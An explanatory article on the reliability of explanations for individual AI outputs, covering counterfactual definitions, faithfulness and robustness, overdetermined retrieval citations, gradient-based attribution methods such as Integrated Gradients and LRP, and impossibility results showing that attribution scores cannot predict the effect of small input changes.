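# How reliable are explanations of individual AI outputs?

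## What does an explanation of a single output claim, and when is it reliable?

An explanation of an individual AI output describes what a particular answer, prediction or decision depended on. Developers attach explanations to search assistants, diagnostic tools and credit-scoring systems so that users can judge whether to rely on an output and engineers can trace an error. The law sometimes requires them. For example, Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives a rejected loan applicant the right, in certain circumstances, to a clear and meaningful explanation (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*).

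Many of these explanations are attributions, which credit the output to parts of the input, to documents that the system fetched, or to examples from the model's training data. Separate research communities developed these methods, and they still use the term differently. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, observed that language researchers use "attribution" to mean finding a source that backs a statement, while machine-learning researchers use it to mean finding training data that influenced the model.

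An invented example shows all three kinds. Someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks an AI medical assistant, "Can I take ibuprofen for my knee while I am on warfarin?" A search tool fetches five web pages, and software adds their text to the model's input along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model answers that the person should avoid the combination because it raises the risk of bleeding. Below the answer, the screen shows the question again with "ibuprofen" and "warfarin" highlighted, a citation to the second web page, a hospital leaflet, and three texts from the training data labelled "influential examples".

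A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the function again, so the output probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. During training, a program works through example texts and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A gradient lists how fast a quantity such as the loss or the output probability would change under a tiny change to each weight, or to each number that encodes the input.

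### Three counterfactual claims

Philosophers have long tried to define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the modern version to David Lewis. For events that involve chance, he defined a cause as something without which the effect would have been much less likely. This definition suits language models because they produce probabilities.

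Let $p_D(y \mid q, R)$ be the probability that a model with training data $D$ gives answer $y$ to question $q$ with retrieved pages $R$. Highlighting the word "warfarin" is a claim that this probability would fall sharply if the question lacked that word and everything else stayed the same. Citing page 2, the leaflet $r$, as the origin of the answer is a claim that the probability without that page, $p_D(y \mid q, R \setminus r)$, would be sharply lower. Listing a training text $s$ as influential is a claim that the probability would be lower if the model were retrained without that text, giving $p_{D \setminus s}(y \mid q, R)$.

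What counts as "absent" depends on several decisions. If the user deletes "warfarin" and asks again, the search tool will probably fetch different pages, and the answer may change just because the pages did, so a fair test of the highlight has to hold them fixed. The result also depends on what replaces the word. If "aspirin" replaces "warfarin", the advice may well stand, because the new pair also carries a bleeding risk, but with "vitamin C" it probably would not. Both are reasonable ways to remove "warfarin", yet they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the word mattered.

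Whether a training source affected an output also depends on what counts as a different output. Worledge and colleagues use the question of the moon's diameter, to which a model answers "3,475 kilometers". Suppose that a model retrained without some source answers "3,475,000 meters". The loss on the original answer may have changed a good deal, but the meaning is the same, so by a test of meaning the source made no difference. If the retrained model instead answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source did contribute. The training-data methods that Worledge and colleagues reviewed for language models use the loss, so an "influential example" listed under the warfarin answer may not have affected the advice.

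Despite these complications, claims of this form have the merit that they can be shown to be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it, since otherwise almost anything could pass as an explanation. If the user instead asks the assistant for its reasons, the reply is a different kind of explanation and is itself generated text. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it remains unclear whether such stated reasoning matches how the model reached its output.

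### Faithfulness, plausibility and robustness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly states what the output depended on in the model. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that the two should be kept separate and noted that either can occur without the other. They defined faithfulness in terms of the model's "true reasoning process", which nobody can observe directly, so researchers use proxy tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same explanations. Robustness is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under changes that leave the model's behaviour essentially the same.

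Suppose that training taught the medical model to give a warning for any question of the form "can I take this while I am on that", whatever the drugs. Highlights on "ibuprofen" and "warfarin" would then look right but be false, because the warning didn't depend on which drugs were named. Highlights on "can I take" and "while I am on" would be faithful, but most users would assume that the display was broken.

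An explanation method can be stable even if it ignores the model. For example, a tool that simply shades every drug name in every question would still shade the same names if someone reworded the question ten times.

An explanation can be faithful without being robust. Suppose pages 2 and 4 both warn about the combination, and the model takes its answer from whichever comes earlier in its input. If the pages are swapped, the answer stays the same word for word, but the correct citation moves from one page to the other. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out more generally in *Why do explanations fail?* that people tend to treat unstable explanations as a technical fault, but a model's behaviour can itself change abruptly between similar inputs, and a faithful explanation will change with it. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter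 standard. Its tests change the input only in ways that preserve the output, and it counts any resulting shift in the attribution as a fault of the explanation. This is a sensible screen, but a shift doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, because the model can produce the same output in a different way, as it does when the pages are swapped.

Of the possible mismatches, Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

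They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because nice-looking highlights would coincide with correct answers, even though they would have nothing to do with the model's computation. So a gain in users' performance is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Users' approval is not evidence either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it.

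### Two pages, one fact

The warning appears on both page 2 and page 4, which is also a problem for the counterfactual claims. If either page is removed, the model still has the other, so taken literally, neither page made a difference. Yet if both were removed, the assistant might only have told the user to ask a pharmacist. This is overdetermination, where each of several causes would be enough on its own, so removing any one of them changes nothing.

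The standard case in philosophy is several assassins shooting a victim at once. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests for a theory of causation because people have no clear judgement about them. People do have a clear judgement about a similar case, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle a moment before Billy's rock would have. Everybody says that Suzy broke the bottle, although it would have broken without her. Page 2 is like Suzy's rock if a model takes the fact from it but would otherwise have taken the fact from page 4.

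| What the answer rests on | Without page 2 | Without page 4 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 2 only | changes | same | changes |
| Page 4 only | same | changes | changes |
| The two combined, each with half of the fact | changes | changes | changes |
| Either one | same | same | changes |
| Neither, because the model has the fact from training | same | same | same |

A tester who removes one page at a time cannot tell the fourth row from the fifth. This is a serious problem because the answer depends entirely on the retrieved evidence in one case and not at all in the other.

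Both rows occur in practice. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents such as financial reports, where a sentence or summary often repeats a figure from a chart. In 19.5% of the questions in their main test sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location that the benchmark lists as the evidence. They then took questions with such copies that models had answered correctly, and masked first the listed location, then every location they had found. Across four models, each tested on a small sample of 25 to 32 questions, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct after the first mask but not after the second. For one of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, about half of the answers stayed correct even after the second mask, perhaps because the annotation had missed some copies or because the model had the fact from elsewhere.

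For the fifth row, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) replaced a fact throughout the retrieved passages with a false variant and asked the question again. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify kept the original value, which the passages no longer contained. All six models were fairly small, with at most about 15 billion parameters.

A tester can also check what the model answers from each source alone. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, compares the answer from each input alone with the answer from both together. If only one input reproduces the joint answer, that input decided it. If each does so alone, either was enough, and if neither does, the model needed both. Applied to the two web pages, this rule would pick out the fourth row. But a model that learned the fact in training will also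 reproduce the answer from either page alone, so the tester still needs a run with no pages.

Yuan and colleagues state that if two regions contain the same fact, masking one, the other or both cannot show which of them the model used. This matters a great deal if page 2 is a hospital leaflet and page 4 is a forum post, though it may not matter to a user who only wants to know whether the advice rests on the retrieved evidence.

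### This output, or outputs in general

Bove and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global explanations, which concern the behaviour of the whole model. The difference is like that between "smoking caused this man's cancer" and "smoking causes cancer". Even if the medical assistant generally relies on hospital pages more than on forums, this particular answer may have come from a forum. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, also tends to aim at general descriptions, and a correct general description is not enough to show how the model produced a particular answer.

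Similarly, a method that is right on average can be wrong in a particular case. Suppose auditors find that a highlighting method is correct on 95 of 100 test questions. The person on warfarin still can't tell from the screen whether it is correct for their question. The errors may also be concentrated in certain kinds of question, such as those that name two drugs, and the method would then be much less reliable for this person than the average suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg, who call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks, groups of similar inputs and even single inputs. Their proposal leaves open how large an error a standard should tolerate.

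People tend to read more into an explanation than it supports, even when it is correct for the case at hand. Günther and colleagues describe a bank that refuses a 32-year-old a loan and explains that she should raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. This can be true of the model. She then saves for two years and applies again at 34, assuming that being older won't hurt her application and that a balance above $14,000 is at least as good as exactly $14,000. With a complicated model both assumptions can fail, and she can't tell from the explanation whether they hold. Similarly, a correct highlight on "warfarin" does not show what the assistant would have advised about a different blood thinner.

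### Who can check

Who can verify an explanation depends on what is needed to compute it. Gradient-based highlights require the model's weights, so anyone with the hardware can recompute them for a model with public weights, but usually only the developer can for a closed model. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that gradients need only one or a few passes through the model, whereas removing input parts one by one takes at least as many runs as there are parts. Outsiders can use this slower method without the weights, provided the interface lets them hold the retrieved pages constant.

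Explanations that cite training examples are the hardest to verify. The usual methods of estimating an example's influence require the model's weights and training data. The direct test, retraining the model without the example, is too expensive for a large language model. Users, and nearly everyone else outside the company that trained the model, therefore have to trust a list of "influential examples" without being able to check it.

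Anyone can check whether a cited page supports an answer by reading both, for example by opening the hospital leaflet to see whether it warns against ibuprofen with warfarin. But Worledge and colleagues point out that the result of this check doesn't depend on the model, since the leaflet would support the same sentence equally well if a different model had written it. The check therefore can't establish whether the page contributed to the answer. Someone who controls the retrieved pages can test whether the answer depended on the fact being in them by running the system again after removing the leaflet and every other page that states the same fact. If more than one page stated it, this test can't identify which page the model used.

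## How do gradient-based methods score the parts of an input?

To highlight "ibuprofen" and "warfarin", the assistant's software needs a number for each word in the question. Gradient-based methods calculate these numbers from derivatives of the model's output. A forward pass runs the model on an input, and a backward pass then works back through the model's layers to compute the derivative of one chosen output with respect to every input number at once. For an image, the input numbers are the red, green and blue values of each pixel. For text, they are the numbers in each token's embedding, the list that represents the token inside the model.

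Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, which give a score to each class, such as "elephant" or "microscope".

### From plain gradients to Integrated Gradients

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would change the class score. The method builds on linear models, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Each pixel's score is the absolute value of its derivative, using the largest value across the three colour channels.

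The gradient measures how quickly the output changes as each part of the input changes, not how much each part contributes to the output. Take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The gradient is (3, 2), so $x_1$ gets the higher score only because $x_2$ is the larger number. One remedy, called gradient times input, is to multiply each derivative by the corresponding input value. In a linear model with no constant term, this gives exactly what each part adds to the output. For $x_1 x_2$, it gives (6, 6), which adds up to 12, twice the output.

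Both methods also fail where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so the input gets a score of 0, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their solution, Integrated Gradients, needs a reference input $x'$ to compare the actual input with (most papers call it a "baseline"). The score of part $i$ is

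$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f(z_\alpha)\,d\alpha, \qquad z_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,x' + \alpha x.$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the derivative with respect to part $i$, and the point $z_\alpha$ moves in a straight line from the reference to the input as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The method averages the derivative along this path and multiplies the result by the distance part $i$ moves. In the flat example, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. With a reference of 1, the whole path is flat and the score is 0.

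For the product, the path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) passes through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 3. For $x_2$, the derivative is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and multiplying by the distance of 3 also gives 3. The two scores add up to the output of 6.

This sum is no accident. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference:

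$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

By the chain rule, the derivatives multiplied by the distances add up to the rate at which the output changes along the path. Adding up that rate over the whole path gives the total change in the output.

Completeness also lets users check the arithmetic. Software can't compute the average exactly, so it averages the derivatives at evenly spaced points. With five points, the derivatives in the flat example are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 0.8 instead of 1. A user who sees this gap knows to add points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

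However, completeness is only one equation, with one unknown score for each part of the input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that such a problem has infinitely many solutions. For example, a path that first raises $x_1$ from 0 to 2 and then $x_2$ from 0 to 3 gives scores of (0, 6), which also add up to 6.

Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line because it treats interchangeable parts equally. They claimed that no other path does so, but later researchers found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that four sets of requirements each single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods.

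Those requirements are still a choice, and other respectable methods can give different scores. The Shapley value, from game theory, switches the parts from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and averages each part's effect on the output over every possible order. If a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and the input is (1, 3) with a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

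Suppose two web pages state the same fact, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the corresponding page is present and 0 if it is absent. If either page is enough for the model, the output is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. With both present, the function is flat and the plain gradient is zero for each page, but Integrated Gradients gives each page 1/2. It gives the same scores for $x_1 x_2$, where the model needs both pages, so complete scores can't tell a user what removing one page would do.

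### Choosing the reference input

Integrated Gradients explains the difference between the output at the input and the output at a reference, so its scores hold only for that reference. In the flat example, the score of 1 correctly explains why the output is higher at 2 than at 0, and the score of 0 correctly reflects that the output is the same at 2 as at 1.

The choice of reference matters even between references that have the same output. If the reference for the product at (2, 3) is (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output at the reference is still 0, but the scores change from (3, 3) to (0, 6) because $x_1$ now has the same value in the reference and the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same function at (1, 1) to show that two attributions can disagree without either being wrong.

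Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image. An output near zero isn't enough by itself, because someone could make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero. If that picture were the reference, the attribution would partly reflect those changes.

If the baseline is a black image, black pixels in the input always score zero, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. This happens even if the model identified a black cat by its colour. Sarpong and Commey list alternative baselines, including the average image, a blurred copy of the input, and an average over many references drawn from the data.

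For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero. No real token has this embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. They tested the method on a model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. As expected, the scores marked "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, but they also marked "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no answer, a pattern a developer would want to know about.

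The reference can also be a real word. For example, if replacing "warfarin" with "aspirin" leaves the advice equally probable, the score for "warfarin" must be zero by completeness.

### Smoothing, regions and relevance

On images, plain gradients often produce speckled maps, because the derivative can change sharply between almost identical inputs. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

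$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sarpong and Commey show that, with enough copies, this average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. Some implementations average the absolute values instead, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

Noise helps only partly with flat regions. In the flat example at $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 1 puts about 16% of the copies below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives a score of 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the score falls to 0.02. The user's noise setting changes the score about sevenfold, and neither score satisfies completeness.

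Grad-CAM avoids speckle by scoring regions. It applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers contain grids of numbers called feature maps. Each map records how strongly some pattern, such as fur, appears at each position. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ at position $(i, j)$ and there are $Z$ positions, Grad-CAM computes

$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k a_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

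Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight equal to its average derivative, adds up the weighted maps, discards negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The averaging can erase real contributions. If a map's derivative is +1 on the left half of the image and −1 on the right, its weight is zero and the map disappears from the explanation. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying the derivative and the map position by position.

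Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) returns to individual inputs and still needs only one backward pass. It starts with the output as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it down layer by layer. In the basic rule, a unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units below it in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight in the sum that forms unit $j$. Software adds a small constant to the denominator because the division becomes unstable near zero. Without such adjustments, the total relevance stays the same in every layer, so the final scores add up to the output. In networks built from sums and the function $\max(0, x)$, without constant terms, this rule gives the same result as gradient times input.

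The weakness of LRP is that its scores can depend on how a programmer wrote the function. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that return the same output for every input:

$$f = \max(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)),$$
$$g = \max(0,\ \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)).$$

At (3, 1), both networks return 1. In the first network, the two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the final sum. If the constant gets no relevance, LRP's basic rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In the second network, the contributions and the scores are both 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because it depends only on the function. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as independent of the implementation under its standard rules in certain architectures, but these two networks show that this doesn't hold generally.

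LRP needs additional rules for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In a step called attention, a transformer combines information from different tokens by multiplying it by weights computed from the same tokens, so both factors depend on the input, as in $x_1 x_2$. AttnLRP, a version of LRP from 2024, splits the relevance of such a product equally between the two factors. In the worked example, this gives (3, 3), whereas gradient times input gave (6, 6). Relevance patching, from 2025, uses LRP's rules to score components inside the model instead of words. It estimates how the output would change if a researcher replaced a component's activity with its activity from a run on a different prompt.

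### Which output does the explanation concern?

An image classifier gives one score per class, but a language model gives a raw score $s$ to every token in its vocabulary at every step. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities, so the probability of token $a$ is $p_a = e^{s_a} / \sum_b e^{s_b}$.

Suppose the assistant's reply about ibuprofen begins with "No". A developer could explain either the probability or the raw score of that token. The derivative of the probability $p$ with respect to the token's raw score is $p(1-p)$. If the model gives "No" a probability of 99.9%, this derivative is about 0.001, and the problem of flat regions returns.

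The developer could also explain why the model wrote "No" instead of "Yes". The difference between the two log-probabilities is $s_{\text{No}} - s_{\text{Yes}}$, because the denominators cancel. Integrated Gradients is linear, so the scores for this difference are the scores for "No" minus the scores for "Yes". Suppose the words "Can I" contribute 4 to both raw scores because they make a yes-or-no answer likely, while "warfarin" contributes 2 to "No" and −1 to "Yes". An explanation of "No" alone would highlight "Can I", but an explanation of the difference gives 0 to "Can I" and 3 to "warfarin", which is much closer to what the user wants to know.

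To explain the whole answer, the developer can use its log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each input part's score for the answer is then the sum of its scores for the individual tokens. But these include tokens like "the" and "because", so the highlights reflect the answer's phrasing as well as its advice.

The method also returns a separate score for each number in a token's embedding, often thousands of them, so a display has to combine them into one score per token. Adding them preserves completeness, but opposite signs cancel, so a token with scores of 3 and −3 appears irrelevant. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives about 4.2 for the same token, but loses both the sign and completeness.

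Splitting a word into several tokens can also affect its score. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that uses probabilities instead of gradients. It compares the probability of the response with the average across all tokens that could have filled one position in the prompt. The label "Sentence" scored high in several small models but lower in GPT-Neo, which splits the word in two. The score may be lower because each piece makes the other easy to guess.

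### Credit that passes through earlier tokens

A language model reads its own earlier words as input. If the assistant first writes "Warfarin slows clotting" and then "so avoid ibuprofen", the second statement may depend on the word "warfarin" in the question mostly through the first statement. A gradient for the second statement treats the first as fixed text, so the direct scores for the question omit this indirect influence. The usual practice is to compute scores for each generated token separately, discard those assigned to earlier generated tokens, and add up those assigned to the prompt.

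*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposed a method called CAGE that keeps this credit and passes it back. It can use Integrated Gradients or any other method that scores the input of a single step. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1.

Suppose the first statement gets 0.9 of its credit from "warfarin" in the question and 0.1 from "ibuprofen". The second statement gets 0.1 directly from "warfarin", 0.3 from "ibuprofen" and 0.6 from the first statement. By direct credit alone, "ibuprofen" matters three times as much as "warfarin". CAGE splits the 0.6 between the two words in the same proportions as the first statement's credit. "Warfarin" then gets $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64$ and "ibuprofen" gets $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36$.

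For longer texts, let $A$ be the matrix in which each row contains the direct credit for one token. The total credit along all routes is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends because a token can only depend on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five underlying methods. In one test they removed sentences from the prompt, starting with the highest-scored, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in their main results. The average improvement was 16% on mathematics problems and 11% on two other datasets.

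Their abstract gives a higher figure, average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%, but this comes from a different measure on the mathematics problems alone. They inserted irrelevant sentences into each problem and counted how many of the relevant sentences received roughly equal shares of the credit. A method therefore scores higher for spreading credit evenly, even if the model relied on one sentence more than the others. With Integrated Gradients as the underlying method, the score rose for two of the four models and fell slightly for the other two.

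CAGE's construction also limits it. It sets negative scores to zero, so a word that made the output less likely gets no credit. Walker and Ewetz report that results got much worse when they relaxed this rule or the rescaling. Because the credit always adds up to 1, an answer the model knew from training still appears to rest entirely on the prompt. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence and do not claim that it describes the model's internal computation.

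### Costs and choices to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a heatmap should be reported with them. For a language model, these include which token or difference is explained, whether the target is a raw score, a probability or a log-probability, and how the software combined the embedding scores. The table lists the other choices and roughly how much computation it takes to explain one output.

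| Method | Backward passes | Scores add up to | Choices to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | no fixed total | signed or absolute values |
| Gradient times input | 1 | the output, in special cases such as linear models with no constant | how the input is scaled |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300, sometimes 1,000 | output minus output at the reference | reference, number of points, remaining error in the total |
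| SmoothGrad | one per noisy copy | no fixed total | noise level, number of copies, signed or absolute values |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | no fixed total | layer |
| LRP | 1, with modified rules | the output, approximately | rule for each layer |
| CAGE | those of the underlying method, for each generated token or sentence | 1 for each token or sentence explained | underlying method and its settings, tokens or sentences |

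The computation CAGE needs grows quickly with the length of the answer. With Integrated Gradients at 100 points, an answer of 200 tokens takes 20,000 backward passes. Scoring whole sentences instead, as Walker and Ewetz did, takes 1,000 passes if the answer has ten sentences.

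## What can such scores tell us about how the model would respond to a changed input?

A high Integrated Gradients score for "savings" does not reliably show that saving more would help a rejected loan applicant, though she will probably read it that way. The method compares her application with a reference, such as an applicant with no savings, while she wants to know the effect of saving slightly more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a family of methods, including Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing on questions like hers.

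### The same score for opposite behaviour

Let $t$ be the applicant's savings in tens of thousands of dollars. She has 10,000 dollars, so $t = 1$, and the reference is 0. Suppose the bank uses one of two models, each of which returns a higher number for a better applicant. The steady model is $f(t) = t$. The peaked model's output rises at slope 4 to 2 at $t = 0.5$, then falls at slope 2 to 1 at $t = 1$. Beyond $t = 1$, each model's slope stays unchanged.

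| | Steady model | Peaked model |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the reference, $t = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Output for the applicant, $t = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients score | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient at $t = 1$ | 1 | −2 |
| Output at $t = 1.1$ | 1.1 | 0.8 |

For the peaked model, the slope is 4 on half of the path and −2 on the other half, so the average is 1. Every complete method must give both models a score of 1, because savings are the only input and the output differs from the reference by 1 in both cases. But another 1,000 dollars would help her under the steady model and hurt her under the peaked one.

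A third model could rise to 1 at $t = 0.5$ and stay flat from there, and its score would also be 1. So a score of 1 is compatible with extra savings raising the output, lowering it or leaving it unchanged. It does show that the output depends on savings somewhere between 0 and 10,000 dollars. A score of zero doesn't show that the output is independent of savings in that range, because a model whose output rose to 2 and fell back to 0 would also score zero.

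### The user's question as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The two hypotheses are that a little more savings would raise the output and that it wouldn't. A test is any rule that turns a score into an answer, and the rule may toss a coin. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that the rule answers "it would help" when the score is $s$. If $F_1$ contains the models for which more savings would help, $F_0$ contains the others, and $s_f$ is the score under model $f$, then

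$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(s_f), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in F_0} \big(1 - h(s_f)\big).$$

Here "inf" means the lowest value over the set. These words refer to the worst case over models, rather than to averages over patients as they do in medicine. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 gives the right answer at least 90% of the time for every model in which saving would help.

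Someone who ignores the score and says "it would help" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 whatever percentage the guesser picks. A rule that uses the score can't achieve a higher sum. The score is 1 for both the steady and the peaked model, so the rule gives the answer "it would help" with the same probability, $h(1)$, for both. Its sensitivity is then at most $h(1)$ and its specificity at most $1 - h(1)$, so their sum is at most 1.

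The general theorem, which covers models with many inputs, has three conditions. Two are that the method must be complete and linear. Linear means that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Suppose the bank's model adds a function of savings to a function of income. Integrated Gradients then scores savings by the savings function alone, so the earlier example still holds.

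The last condition is that the class of possible models contains functions that behave in either way around the applicant and bend elsewhere so that the scores come out equal. Neural networks meet this condition easily. For savings of zero or more, a network with two units can represent the peaked model, $4\max(0, t) - 6\max(0, t - 0.5)$.

The theorem also covers SHAP, a widely used application of the Shapley value that usually compares the model's output for one input with its average output over many inputs from the data. Under SHAP, the steady and peaked models may get different scores because their average outputs can differ. But we can easily fix the example by making the peaked model's output dip somewhere far from the applicant, so that the averages match.

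Switching to another method of the same kind is unlikely to help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. The axioms were never tied to a question a user might ask. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) similarly criticizes the early image methods for lacking guarantees for any real task.

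### What the theorem leaves open

In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the score divided by the distance from the reference is exactly how much the output changes per unit of input. The counterexample of the peaked model therefore doesn't apply, and the applicant can rely on the score.

Even then, she has to be careful about what she concludes. A model might predict a disease from a blood test reading, which is the true level of some substance plus the machine's drift, and from a second input that records the drift. A good linear model subtracts the drift, so the drift gets a large weight although it has nothing to do with the disease. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP and SHAP all assign importance to suppressor variables. I wouldn't call this unfaithful, since the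 model does respond to the drift, but a doctor who read the drift's score as a sign of illness would be wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues also make an exception for plain gradients, which aren't complete. At $t = 1$ the gradient is 1 for the steady model and −2 for the peaked one, so it answers the applicant's question correctly for a small enough change. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) helps explain why gradients and Integrated Gradients can give different answers. It shows that eight popular methods all approximate the model by a simpler function and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. The gradient uses the immediate surroundings of the input, while Integrated Gradients uses the path from the reference, most of which is far from the applicant.

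A gradient sometimes predicts the effect of only very small changes. An applicant with 4,900 dollars in savings gets a gradient of 4 from the peaked model, which suggests that saving more would raise her output considerably. But if she saves another 500 dollars, she passes the peak and her output falls from 1.96 to 1.92.

This can't happen if the slope is known to change slowly. Suppose it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of $t$, and the gradient at the applicant's savings is $s > 0$. After an increase of $r$, the slope is still at least $s - \beta r$, so the output has risen by at least $sr - \beta r^2/2$. This is positive for any increase smaller than $2s/\beta$. With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 4$, the gradient has the right sign for any increase under 5,000 dollars.

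Under the same assumption, the slope at $t = 1$ in this example differs from the average slope on the path by at most $\beta/2$, so an Integrated Gradients score of 1 guarantees that the output is rising there whenever $\beta$ is below 2. The peaked model violates the assumption for every $\beta$, because its slope jumps from 4 to −2 at a single point.

### Asking the model directly

The applicant could also skip the scores and run the model with 11,000 dollars. One query would show her whether the output is 1.1 or 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach. They say that once the task is stated precisely, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than many complicated attribution methods. Similarly, the user on warfarin can find out what the assistant would say about a different blood thinner by asking about that drug.

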